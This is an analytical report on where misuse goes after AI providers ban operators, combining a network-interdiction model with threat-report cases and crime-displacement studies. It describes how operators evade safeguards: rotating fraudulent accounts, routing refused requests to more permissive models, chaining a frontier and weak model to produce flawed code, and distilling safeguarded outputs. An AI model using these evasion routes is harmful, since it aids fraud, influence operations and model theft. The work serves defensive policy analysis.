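In the second row, a sensible operator does more harm after the ban. The operator is still worse off, because 100 tasks minus two set-up costs leaves the equivalent of 60 to 80 tasks, down from 90. The increase in harm occurs only if costs fall in a narrow range and the operator was already short of capacity. It disappears if O completes only half its tasks, because the flow then cannot exceed 85. A ban that increases misuse is therefore possible but should be rare.

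### What to look for after a ban

The model predicts that small operators recover all of their volume and large ones only part of it. With one new route, the displacement ratio in the example is 100% for the operator with 40 tasks a day and 83% for the operator with 100. A finding that the largest operations recover as fully as one-person scams would count against the model, unless the large operations had far more spare routes.

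Where a banned operator goes should depend on how much of the work each route can complete. An operator who sends bulk messages can use almost any AI model and should often end up on an open-weight one. An operator whose tasks are too hard for weaker models should return to the same provider or switch to a comparable one. The interdiction model's prediction is less definite when the operator has more capacity than work. After the ban on A1, an operator with both new routes can send anywhere from 20 to 40 tasks through A2 and the rest through O. Every such split completes 100 tasks, so the interdiction model doesn't predict which one the operator will use.

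Modelling how quickly the operator recovers requires the multi-period version of the model. Kosmas and colleagues give each potential link a delay, the number of periods before it can carry flow, and the operator tries to maximise the total flow over all periods. Suppose A2 takes two days to set up and O takes five. The flow is then 30 tasks a day for the first two days, 70 for the next three, and 100 after that. At the old rate of 90 a day, the operator would have completed 180 more tasks by the end of day five. It then makes up 10 a day and catches up on day 23. A ban that eventually raises the daily flow can therefore still keep total misuse lower than it would have been for about three weeks.

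The delays could also be random. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models how long adversaries need to find a substitute for an AI model whose developer restricts access to it. Each route j becomes available after a random time Tⱼ with a constant rate λⱼ. If the routes are independent, the wait for the first one is

T = min Tⱼ ~ Exp(Σλⱼ), with a mean of 1/Σλⱼ.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that new accounts take 2.5 days on average (a rate of 0.4 per day) and self-hosting takes 10 days (0.1 per day). The mean wait until one of them is ready is 1/(0.4 + 0.1) = 2 days, and the accounts have an 80% chance of being ready first. If an identity check shut off new accounts completely, the mean wait would rise to 10 days. Commey's illustrative rate for sophisticated adversaries implies a mean wait of about 1.05 years, but that rate is for a capability that people can't get just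 by signing up.

This destination differs from MFNIP-R's. An operator who takes the first available route will usually return to Provider A, while one who can add a single route and wants the most capacity will wait for O. Commey also separates sophisticated adversaries from opportunistic ones, who may have almost no way to get a substitute. If the same holds after account bans, organised groups should reappear within days and many casual users should not reappear.

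The value of a linked ban should also depend on the operator. If O does the job well, a linked ban prevents no more tasks than a ban on A1 alone when the operator can add only one route, but 20 more a day when the operator can add both. If O completes half its tasks, a linked ban prevents 15 more a day with one route and 30 more with two. Linked bans should therefore make the most difference against operators who need a frontier model (one of the most capable available).

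### Three simpler predictions

MFNIP-R is worth its complexity only if it predicts better than a simpler model. The simplest alternative is to assume that the banned work stops and everything else continues. *Optimal Interdiction of Unreactive Markovian Evaders* (2009) uses a version of this assumption. It models evaders who move through a network according to fixed probabilities and do not respond to the interdictor. This suits cases where the evader is a process rather than a rational agent, such as an abandoned script that keeps calling a closed account.

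A second possibility is that displaced work follows market share. Operators may choose a new service the way other customers do, because it is well known, cheap or already familiar. Suppose Provider A has 50% of ordinary use, Provider B has 30% and open-weight models have 20%. Of the 60 lost tasks, 30 would then go to Provider A, 18 to Provider B and 12 to open-weight models.

Operators may also move to whichever service has the weakest safeguards. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) offers some indirect support for this, though it covers where misuse developed rather than where banned users went. It traces non-consensual sexual deepfakes to open-weight models and the sites that distribute them, and argues that companies' decisions, such as whether to filter sexual material effectively when training a video model, predictably shape where misuse occurs.

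The table applies each prediction to the 100-task operator, with O completing every task.

| Prediction | Flow after a ban on A1 | Where the replacement work goes | Flow after a linked ban on A1 and A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFNIP-R, one new route | 80 | 50 to O | 80 |
| MFNIP-R, both new routes | 100 | 20–40 to A2, the rest to O | 80 |
| No displacement | 30 | Nowhere | 30 |
| Market share | 90 | 30 to new accounts with A, 18 to B, 12 to open-weight models | 90 |
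| Weakest safeguards | 80 | 50 to O | 80 |

The market-share prediction leaves out capacity, so it gives B 18 more tasks even though B's accounts are full. Here, MFNIP-R with one new route gives the same results as the weakest-safeguards prediction, so seeing an operator move to an open-weight model would not favour either. The two predictions differ when the open-weight model does the job badly. If O completes half its tasks, the MFNIP-R operator opens A2 and reaches 70, while an operator who looks only for weak safeguards still goes to O and reaches 55. Observing operators with difficult tasks would therefore help distinguish the two predictions.

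A more serious problem is that MFNIP-R can fit almost any outcome after the fact. It predicts 30 with no new routes, 80 with one and 100 with two, so an analyst who sees the result first can choose the number of routes to match. A fair test requires fixing the operator's options, capacities and budget before the ban. The simpler predictions leave much less room for such adjustment.

### Who knows what, and who gives up

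Provider A lacks the full information that MFNIP-R assumes. It would need to know about A2, B and O to work out that a linked ban is worth 20 tasks a day. Even finding A2 is difficult. *Magnet* (2026) describes a method for detecting users who assemble a harmful capability in pieces over many sessions. The method connects sessions by user ID and assumes that the attacker does not spread the work over several accounts. The user-level defence in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* also needs a stable identifier such as an account. If Provider A connects A2 with A1 with probability p, an operator who can add both routes has an expected flow of 100 − 20p after an attempted linked ban.

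The operator may know little as well. *Interdiction of a Markovian Evader* (2010) argues that evaders have unreliable and incomplete information, so it models their movements with probabilities instead of assuming they respond optimally. In the example, an operator who tossed a coin to choose between A2 and O would average 75 tasks a day, compared with 80 for one who always chose the better route. The loss is small because both routes are decent. It would be much larger if one of them were a reseller who took the money and disappeared.

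A larger omission is that the operator in MFNIP-R never gives up, since maximising flow always means using whatever capacity remains. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, take almost the opposite approach. They model a single provider and treat a ban as lost time. They propose hiring testers to get harmful requests past the provider's safeguards. A tester who would have lost an account keeps it but has extra time added to their score, and a separate test of the identity checks determines how much. The chance that an attempt succeeds then follows

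p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Here r is the number of harmful requests, Q is the number an unhindered user makes per day, and E(r) is the time lost to safeguards. In this equation, safeguards don't change the chance of success after r requests, but they increase the time it takes to make them. If a plan needs 100 requests at 10 a day, and safeguards add five days, it takes 15 days instead of 10. Someone willing to spend 12 days would finish the requests without safeguards, but would give up before finishing them with safeguards in place.

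Clymer and colleagues designed this approach to model novices with less than $30,000 who attempt misuse on a very large scale, and they describe it as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It accounts for other companies' models only in its estimate of how much risk would exist without the assistant. It therefore allows for operators quitting after a ban, but not for their switching to another service. MFNIP-R allows only for switching. Including both can make a large difference. If a quarter of operators like the one in the example quit after the ban and the rest added O, the average flow would be 60 tasks a day instead of 80.

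### When one task needs two models

The worked example assumes that any route can do any task from start to finish. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) shows why this assumption can fail. In the paper's setup, an adversary has a set of models M and, in each round, chooses a model and a prompt based on everything produced so far. The adversary wins by producing an output that meets a malicious goal and loses after N unsuccessful rounds. Having several models helps when their strengths differ. A frontier model can do the parts of a job that are difficult but harmless in themselves, and a weaker model with few restrictions can do the parts that are harmful but easy.

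Jones and colleagues tested this on 300 programming tasks in which the finished code had to work and also contain a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, completed none of them alone, mostly because it refused. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, completed about 2% in a single attempt and 3% when it worked in steps. Together, the two models completed 43%. OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the results and another model wrote the tasks, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain, but the jump from 3% to 43% is too large for judging errors to explain. All of these models are long out of date.

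The result doesn't fit well in a network of parallel routes, because the job passes through both models in series. Losing access to Claude 3 Opus would remove nearly all of the adversary's capacity. But since Claude 3 Opus completed nothing alone, it would be a route with zero capacity in a parallel network, and MFNIP-R would predict that losing it has no effect. The network needs a route that runs through the frontier model and then the weaker one.

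A provider that closes such a route may still achieve little, because users can switch to another capable model. Llama 2 70B completed 39% of the tasks when paired with either of Anthropic's two smaller Claude 3 models, about four percentage points less than with Opus. The gain from combining models also varied with the weaker model. The smaller Mistral 7B completed 24% alone and 50% with Opus, so losing every frontier model would have about halved its completion rate, while nearly eliminating Llama's.

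Combined use also makes a ban less likely, because the frontier provider may see only harmless requests. Jones and colleagues do not model bans. Their adversary never loses access to a model, and its only capacity limit is the number of rounds. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) found that harmless-looking answers from a well-protected frontier model could make an open-source model better at harmful tasks. The capacity of O may therefore depend on how long the operator had access to Provider A, and a ban cannot reverse what the operator has already transferred.

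### More than one round

MFNIP-R ends after one ban and one response, but a provider can also ban the replacement accounts. Ketkov and Prokopyev (2018), in *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information*, study a repeated contest in which the interdictor initially knows only part of the network. In each round, the interdictor blocks up to k known links whose loss would hurt the evader most. The evader then takes a path through the remaining links, and the interdictor learns which links are on that path and their costs.

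Borrero and colleagues had already shown that this simple policy eventually performs as well as one based on full knowledge of the network, provided that the evader always takes the shortest open path. Ketkov and Prokopyev simulated an evader who plans ahead by considering what each path would reveal to the interdictor. This evader usually did better than one who took the shortest path every time, even when the interdictor's observations were noisy. This suggests that a provider learns less from an operator who plans ahead than from one who doesn't. The setting differs from account bans in that blocked links reopen after each round and the evader wants a short path rather than a large flow.

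Repeated bans also make the speed of detection matter, an effect that a single round cannot represent. Suppose the operator replaces A1 with an equally large pool each time Provider A bans it. If each pool lasts L days and takes R days to replace, the operator completes an average of 60 × L/(L + R) tasks a day. With nine days of use and one day of replacement, the average is 54, and Provider A bans three pools a month. If Provider A instead finds each pool after one day, the average falls to 30 and the number of bans rises to fifteen. The operator returns after every ban in both cases, but faster detection reduces the tasks it completes by nearly half.

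## What have operators done after AI providers banned them?

Providers rarely publish what a banned operator did next. Anthropic and OpenAI have described dozens of misuse operations in their threat reports but followed only a few past the ban. The largest of those few involve companies that collect Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice known as distillation.

### Companies that copy a model's answers

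Operators whom Anthropic links to Alibaba reached Claude through two main pools of fraudulent accounts. After Anthropic banned the first pool, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators "quickly shifted" their traffic to the second. Anthropic does not say how long this took.

This was a return, since Claude kept processing the requests. It fits the prediction that operators who need a frontier model will go back to one, but it is weaker evidence for restructuring. If the second pool was already running when the first one closed, as Anthropic's wording suggests, the operators sent more traffic through an existing link without adding a new one, which plain MFNIP allows. People outside Anthropic can't calculate a displacement ratio, the share of the lost traffic that moved to the second pool, because the published total of 151 million exchanges covers both pools.

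DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, has a longer history of this kind. Microsoft and OpenAI blocked accounts possibly linked to it in the autumn of 2024, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek*. OpenAI later told the US Congress that DeepSeek was using disguised methods to copy American models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. DeepSeek then appeared in Anthropic's first disclosure about distillation, in February 2026, and again in September. DeepSeek may well have been using both companies' models throughout, so these reports don't establish that it switched from OpenAI to Anthropic.

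Two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, appear in both of Anthropic's disclosures. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* puts the February total for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax at more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Over 13 million of those exchanges came from MiniMax, according to the online journal Just Security, and Anthropic attributed over 150,000 to DeepSeek. That leaves roughly 3 million for Moonshot.

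| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February 2026 | Exchanges disclosed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Roughly 3 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count; ran its own resale service through a shell company |

Bans did not keep these companies away. Just Security reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. The companies could also redirect their work quickly when they had not been banned. Anthropic found that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

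At face value, DeepSeek's use grew about eightyfold after the first disclosure. The interdiction model implies that a ban should not increase use if the operator could have opened the same accounts anyway and nothing else changes. But months passed, Anthropic released better models, and DeepSeek began forwarding some of its own customers' requests to Claude, which probably raised the July count. The two disclosures also cover different lengths of time, and Anthropic may have become better at attribution. The growth therefore doesn't refute the model, though it fits poorly with the prediction that large operators recover only part of their volume.

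Most of the evidence in these cases comes from Anthropic, the injured party, although industry partners corroborated some of the February findings. According to eSecurity Planet, China's Ministry of Commerce said on 9 September that similar accusations by the US government lacked factual and legal grounds, and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique.

### A platform that was back within days

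In May 2026 Anthropic acted against an online platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude and other models. Besides banning every account it had associated with the platform, Anthropic worked with partners to take down the relay networks that carried the traffic, and shared its findings with other AI companies and governments. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform.

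This speed is what we would expect from Commey's distinction between organised and opportunistic adversaries. But the bans also reached only part of the network. Both the operator's own programming and the requests that researchers sent through the platform depended on Claude. The bans interrupted the programming for a few days, while the researchers kept reaching Claude through partner services that do not retain the content of requests. Because that route stayed open throughout, their continued use was not displacement.

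The platform also used other companies' models. Even before the ban, it sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. After the ban, the operator changed the software to send sensitive requests straight to more permissive models, and added a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. The operator made this change because of Claude's refusals, and many of those requests had already been going to other models, so the dates alone would wrongly suggest that the ban caused the switch.

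MFNIP-R cannot represent this because it treats all tasks alike. Suppose such a platform handles 100 requests a day, of which Claude answers 80 and refuses 20. The platform sends those 20 to the competitor before and after the ban. If the ban cuts off access to Claude for three days and the competitor takes none of the other 80 daily requests, the platform loses 240 answers while the competitor's traffic stays the same. Modeling this requires a separate flow for each kind of request, with its own capacity on each route, which operations researchers call a multicommodity flow. Claude's capacity for the refused requests would be zero with or without a ban.

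### Work that moves because of refusals

Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, provides the clearest evidence of why an operator moved. Before the release of GLM 5.3, Zhipu's staff wanted a frontier model's solutions to hacking exercises. They first tried Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up on it after its safeguards spoiled the results. They then switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and to another US company's leading model, "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker", according to Anthropic. The other company's model solved the exercises, and Opus 4.6 mostly graded the answers.

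No ban caused this move, although Zhipu had rotated through 273 disposable accounts in ten days in a separate effort. The case supports the weakest-safeguards prediction, but Zhipu chose weakly guarded models only from among those good enough to learn from. It can set whatever safeguards it likes on its own models, but it didn't use them here because it wanted better answers than they could give. MFNIP-R gives the same result if one treats safeguards as lowering the share of tasks a route completes, so Zhipu's choice doesn't favour either prediction over the other.

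Refusals can also lead someone to use a weaker model from the same provider. One researcher in an unsupported country did restricted work on Claude Sonnet 4, among Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers blocked that work on stronger ones. When Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, the researcher moved to Haiku 4.5, also a weak model. A count of completed tasks would hardly reflect this use of weaker models, but Anthropic considers it a partial success because it judges that they helped much less than its best models would have.

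OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case in which a refusal seems to have changed almost nothing. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, soon to be Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. By the end of the month, the same user was asking it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

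The wider programme had hundreds of staff and ran Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on its own machines, so the planners probably didn't need to find a new source of AI. They may not have used AI for the plan at all. One weak sign that the work suffered is that the campaign's first hashtag was in awkward Japanese and a more natural version appeared only in November, though haste could equally explain this.

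The campaign did badly for other reasons. The user reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days, and the YouTube videos OpenAI found on one of its channels had at most four views each. If flow is measured by people reached rather than tasks completed, the bottleneck was on social media, and closing an AI route upstream would have made little difference.

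### Repeat operators in OpenAI's reports

In October 2024 OpenAI reported banning the accounts of Stop News, a Russian operation that ran fake news sites about Africa and the United Kingdom. A year later OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) announced a second set of bans against the same operation, which had returned to ChatGPT. Its operators now seldom made images, which they had once produced in unusually large numbers. They used ChatGPT to write scripts for short news videos and sometimes to write prompts for another company's video generator.

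The videos are at most a partial switch to another tool. By January 2025, about three months after the first report, an AI-generated newsreader was praising Russia on the operation's TikTok account, and OpenAI could not identify the tool that made it. But the operation seems to have added video to its existing work, and nothing indicates that the operators would have made those videos with ChatGPT if OpenAI had not banned them.

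VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, dates the drop in images to the publication of reports by OpenAI and Meta. Losing accounts can't fully explain the drop, because the operators had regained access to ChatGPT and could have made images with it again. They more likely avoided images because the reports had made such images a recognisable sign of the operation. Publicity may therefore change an operator's methods in ways that a model of lost capacity wouldn't capture.

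The best candidate for a true switch is an operation that OpenAI banned in 2024 and called A2Z. The following year, Anthropic exposed an influence operation on Claude, and OpenAI used the details Anthropic published to help link it to the same actor. OpenAI calls this a striking example of how such actors "can hop between models". However, Anthropic's later discovery doesn't show that the actor began using Claude after OpenAI's ban. If A2Z's operators already had Claude accounts, the ban may have moved some of their work or none.

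OpenAI also observes that scam centres "very often" respond to disruption by trying to restart, with some changes to avoid detection, but it gives no number. After WhatsApp closed its fake investment groups, one Cambodian scam operation told its victims that a competitor had falsely reported it. The operation was trying to keep its existing victims, which may matter more to a scammer than access to any particular model.

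By October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, and its report that month named two, Stop News and A2Z, that it had found active again. These two are about 5% of the total, which can't be taken as a return rate because it counts only operators whom OpenAI or Anthropic caught a second time, recognised and chose to mention in one report. It leaves out, for example, a repeat operator in Kenya that OpenAI had also seen and tipped off Anthropic about.

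### One small operator, and a stock of finished work

Unlike nearly all of the operators described so far, the Bangladeshi operator who rotated through 29 Claude accounts apparently had no employer or paying client. The operator used a simple program to request fake news from Claude in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts. Those minimums equal 100 batches, or only three or four per account.

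Losing a single account would therefore have disrupted this operator very little. Losing all 29 was a bigger setback, but someone who has opened 29 accounts can presumably open more, and many other models could do the same work. The interdiction model would predict a full recovery. Anthropic expects the operator to try again and has built detections for that, but it has not reported a return, so the prediction remains untested.

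Anthropic explains the rotation as a way to get around usage limits and avoid detection, and does not mention earlier bans. The operator seems to have added spare routes before losing one, which Kosmas and colleagues' neighbour rule would have forbidden.

This case also involved stored output, which the flow models don't account for. The operator had a second program that queued finished videos on YouTube a month or more ahead, so new fake news could keep appearing for weeks after Claude had written the last of it. An observer who saw a new video a week after the ban might wrongly conclude that the operator had found another model. In MFNIP-R, whatever enters a node leaves it at once. A model that allowed storage would predict a delay between the ban and any drop in what the public sees.

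The same difficulty arises with an operation that OpenAI calls Nine—emdash Line, which posted about disputes in the South China Sea and appears to have come from China. The Philippine news site Philstar.com found part of it still active on X after OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts. The operators may have moved to another model, written the posts themselves, or posted from a backlog. Any of these would have been easy, since many of the posts were short and repetitive.

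### Operators who already used several services

Some operators already had a second provider before the first one banned them. In an operation that OpenAI named No Bell, a user probably based in Russia used ChatGPT to write articles about African politics under the name of an academic who seems not to exist. OpenAI banned the user and found that, before the ban, the user had also asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini and to modify an image that Gemini had apparently made.

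A year earlier, OpenAI had banned accounts that used, or tried to use, its own models and another US company's in connection with a surveillance operation, according to TechRadar's *Open AI bans multiple accounts found to be misusing ChatGPT*. In 2025, OpenAI banned a Chinese-language phishing group that had been looking into automating its work with DeepSeek. OpenAI could not tell whether the group ever did so.

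How much a second service helps after a ban depends on what that service can do. The No Bell user could have asked Gemini to write the articles as well, without opening a new account. A service that only makes images or voices can't replace a lost language model. To predict displacement, analysts need to know whether the remaining tools could have taken over the banned tool's work, but threat reports usually describe only which tool did what.

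### Did anyone stop?

The published cases include no confirmed instance of an operator quitting, though they include some failed attempts to gain access. Anthropic reports that a Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, attacking about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, and that every attempt to reach the model failed. The group was not responding to a ban, but its failure suggests that an operator may be unable to find another way in when very few organisations have access to a model. The group continued its intrusions using stolen access to models already on sale.

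Zhipu's retreat from Fable is a failure of the same limited kind, because Zhipu abandoned one model and kept the project.

The operators behind Nimbus Hub Consulting, a supposed Hong Kong firm, may have given up after OpenAI banned their ChatGPT accounts. They had used ChatGPT to draft emails in the firm's name that offered paid work to US officials and policy analysts, though OpenAI could not determine whether they sent any. OpenAI judged that the operators were probably in mainland China and reported that the firm's website has gone offline. But they may instead have renamed the firm, which is easy to do with an invented company, or closed the site before the bans.

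The outcome of most bans is unknown, partly because providers usually announce a ban soon after making it, before they can learn much about what the operators did next. OpenAI announced in June that it had banned two clusters of accounts that probably came from China (*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, 2026), and in August it banned a pro-Russian cluster (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). A later report may mention these operators if they come back and OpenAI notices, but if they have quit, there will be nothing to report. It is also not known what followed Google's best-known example of distillation, a campaign that The Decoder describes as involving more than 100,000 requests to Gemini.

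Exits are probably easiest to detect among influence operations, because their output is public. Anthropic banned the account behind about 70 fake news sites, which it traced to a French advertising agency, and published a sample of their addresses. Anyone could check whether those sites are still adding articles. If they stopped after a few weeks and no similar network appeared from the same source, an exit would be at least plausible. This check is impossible for a hacker or a company that collects training data, because their output never becomes public.

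### The cases side by side

The last column gives the prediction that each case fits best, where the evidence allows one.

| Operator | What the provider closed | What followed | Reported speed | Type | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba-linked operators | Nearly 5,000 Claude accounts | Traffic moved to a second pool | "Quickly" | Return | Rerouting, with or without new links |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Claude accounts, up to early 2026 | Further use of Claude | Replacement accounts within hours | Return | Need for a frontier model, though volumes rose |
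| Life-sciences platform | All associated Claude accounts, plus relay networks | New Claude accounts; sensitive requests sent elsewhere | Days | Return, with prior use of other services | MFNIP-R with separate flows |
| Stop News | ChatGPT accounts, 2024 | ChatGPT again, with other companies' video tools | Within a year | Return, perhaps a partial switch | MFNIP-R for the text |
| A2Z | ChatGPT accounts, 2024 | Found on Claude | By the following year | Switch or prior use | Move to a comparable model |
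| Bangladeshi fake-news operator | 29 Claude accounts | No return reported | Unknown | Unknown | None yet |
| Nine—emdash Line | A small network of ChatGPT accounts | Some accounts still posting on X | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| No Bell | One ChatGPT account | Had already used Gemini for images | Unknown | Prior use, outcome unknown | None |
| Nimbus Hub | A few ChatGPT accounts | Website offline | Unknown | Possible exit | No displacement, if it is an exit |
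| Zhipu | Nothing; safeguards degraded the results | Moved to an older Claude model and a rival's model | Unknown | Switch between models, not caused by a ban | Weakest safeguards among capable models |
| Campaign against Takaichi | Nothing; ChatGPT refused | Went ahead without ChatGPT | About two weeks | Prior use of other models | Spare capacity |

Of the nine rows that involve a ban, four are returns, one may be a switch, one may be an exit, and three are unknown. None includes measurements of flow before and after the ban, so none gives the displacement ratio, which is the quantity MFNIP-R is best suited to predicting.

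The time a provider takes to find a returning operator is only an upper limit on how long the return took. "Within a year" for Stop News is the time between two OpenAI announcements, and the operators could have been back on ChatGPT the day after the first. The figure of a few days for the life-sciences platform is more useful, because Anthropic was still watching the operator and dated the actual return.

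None of the cases fits the market-share prediction particularly well, but single cases could hardly support it. Testing it would require data on where hundreds of displaced operators went.

### What the missing cases do to the totals

Providers notice returns much more easily than switches, so four returns against one possible switch is not strong evidence that banned operators come back to the same provider. Suppose a provider bans 100 operators. It recognises some of those who return, learns of one in ten of those who switch, and can never confirm that anyone has quit. The following three situations, with invented numbers, would all produce the same published record of 15 returns and 2 switches.

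| Operators who return | Share of returns recognised | Operators who switch | Operators who quit | Published returns | Published switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | All | 20 | 65 | 15 | 2 |
| 30 | Half | 20 | 50 | 15 | 2 |
| 60 | A quarter | 20 | 20 | 15 | 2 |

Returns make up 88% of the published cases in every row, while the true return rate ranges from 15% to 60%. To narrow this range, the provider would have to estimate how many returning operators it misses, since more case studies of the same kind would not help.

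Published cases of operators returning after a ban probably miss the more careful ones. Providers recognise repeat operators partly by their habits, such as a standard prompt or a particular way of formatting the output, so an operator who changes these is harder to connect with an earlier ban. OpenAI acknowledges a different limit on its view in the June 2025 edition of its threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, where it describes itself as only one part of a larger AI ecosystem.

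The operators who get detailed write-ups are also unusual. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu can pay staff to keep access going, and the life-sciences platform had customers waiting. A teenager who loses a free account after a clumsy attempt at fraud will appear, if at all, as one of the 11.4 million in Anthropic's half-yearly total. If Commey's model is right, such people often have no good substitute and disappear. Threat reports can't test this because they leave them out. The no-displacement prediction could therefore be right for most bans even if it is wrong for every operator in the table of cases.

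Companies also have their own reasons for publishing. A threat report advertises the investigators' skill, and in the distillation cases Anthropic is accusing its commercial competitors, which is reason for caution about its attributions. There is less reason to doubt its account of the life-sciences platform, since Anthropic had little to gain by revealing that an operator it had banned, with partners' help, was back within days.

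Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes a return rate, though each could calculate a rough one from its own records. The provider would take the operators its investigators banned in a given month and calculate the share it had linked to new accounts within, say, 90 days. It would have to count operators rather than accounts, since a single network can replace thousands of accounts. The result would be a minimum, because the provider would miss returns it failed to recognise, and it would not measure how many operators switched to other AI tools.

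## Did misuse reroute as predicted where takedowns could be measured?

Measuring how much misuse moved after a ban requires data from several services, which no AI provider has. Researchers who study other illegal markets have come closer because they can compare a whole market before and after a takedown. Cyberattacks leave traces regardless of which website sold them, Bitcoin's public ledger records trade on darknet markets, and police record where they seize drugs.

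### Crime that moves next door

Criminologists have long asked about displacement between places. If one neighbourhood gets better locks and lighting, do burglars simply work in the next one? Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, proposed a measure called the *weighted displacement quotient* (WDQ). It uses crime counts from three areas: a response area R, where the police acted; a buffer area D, where the crime might go; and a comparison area C, which neither the police action nor the displaced crime should reach. With 0 for the period before the action and 1 for the period after,

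WDQ = (D₁/C₁ − D₀/C₀) / (R₁/C₁ − R₀/C₀).

Dividing by C removes changes that happened everywhere. Suppose burglaries fall from 200 to 120 in the response area and rise from 100 to 120 in the buffer, while the comparison area (C) stays at 400. The WDQ is 0.05/(−0.20) = −0.25, so displacement to the buffer offset a quarter of the reduction. At −1, displacement would offset all of it. The measure only makes sense if crime fell in the response area, because otherwise the police action had nothing to displace.

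A positive WDQ means that crime also fell in the buffer, which criminologists call *diffusion of benefits*. This may happen, for example, because offenders don't know where the new measures stop. In a real case from a Center for Problem-Oriented Policing guide for police, crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the response area and from 178 to 157 in the buffer, but rose from 308 to 318 in the comparison area. The guide gives a WDQ of 0.411, but its figures work out to 0.26.

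Unlike the displacement ratio, the WDQ doesn't count returns to the same provider as displacement. The earlier operator lost 60 tasks a day to Provider A's ban, then regained 30 through new accounts at A and 10 by other routes. The displacement ratio is 40/60, or 67%. With Provider A as the response area, the other routes as the buffer and no change in the comparison group, the WDQ is 10/(−30), or −0.33. The 30 returned tasks only reduce the measured drop at A, which makes the ban look weaker. There could therefore be much displacement even with a WDQ near zero if most operators came back to the same provider.

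Crime displacement between places is less common than many people assume. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of crime-prevention projects and found displacement in 26% of the 574 observations and diffusion of benefits in 27%. Where displacement occurred, it was usually smaller than the crime reduction in the response area. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that the reviewers counted any evidence "consistent with" either effect, and it recommends the figures only as a general guide. A later review of 43 studies of larger areas, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, also found displacement was not common.

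These reviews are a good reason not to assume that every ban just moves the problem. But they mostly concern physical places, where a burglar who moves has to travel and learn new streets. Someone who loses an AI account can sign up for another service without travelling, so online takedowns are a better comparison.

### DDoS-for-hire sites

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or home internet connection with unwanted traffic. Sites called *booters* sell these attacks to people with little technical skill, often for about $20 a month. Their customers include teenagers who disrupt online school exams and gamers who knock opponents offline.

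In December 2018 police seized 15 booter domains. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) found only a temporary reduction in attacks in five months of traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers. One booter was soon back under a new domain. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used booters' own usage reports and a five-year record of attacks, and also found a drop that lasted a few weeks.

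Police in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands then ran a larger campaign in two waves. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), who studied it in *Assessing the Aftermath*, had unusually good access because some of them had monitored and ranked the booters for the police beforehand. They also hosted the warning page to which the police redirected the seized domains, so they could count the people who still tried to visit those sites.

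| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48, about half of those operating | 11, nine of them for the second time |
| Booters that came back | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median time to come back | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Visits to the new domains | 80–90% below the old level | Very few, falling to almost none |
| Effect on the number of attacks | A drop of up to about six weeks | No significant effect |

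Selection probably explains much of the rise in the return rate from 52% to 100%. The less committed operators had quit after the first wave, so the second wave mostly hit people who had already come back once. An AI provider that measured returns only among repeat offenders would likewise overestimate the overall return rate.

Four sources recorded the drop in attacks after the first wave. The last column is calculated from Vu and colleagues' regression coefficients, which account for trend and season.

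| Source | Weekly attacks before and after | Estimated drop |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch (decoy servers that attackers try to exploit) | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot (a second set of decoy servers) | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% |
| Netscout (alerts from a security company's customers, UDP attacks only) | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% |
| Booters' own statistics | 55 million to 45 million | 13% |

The attacks most associated with booters use an internet protocol called UDP. Netscout's count of attacks that use another protocol, TCP, did not fall significantly, which suggests the seizures had at least some effect of their own. But attacks often dip around Christmas. Two of the four sources also show a significant drop in December 2021, when there was no takedown, so Vu and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper limit.

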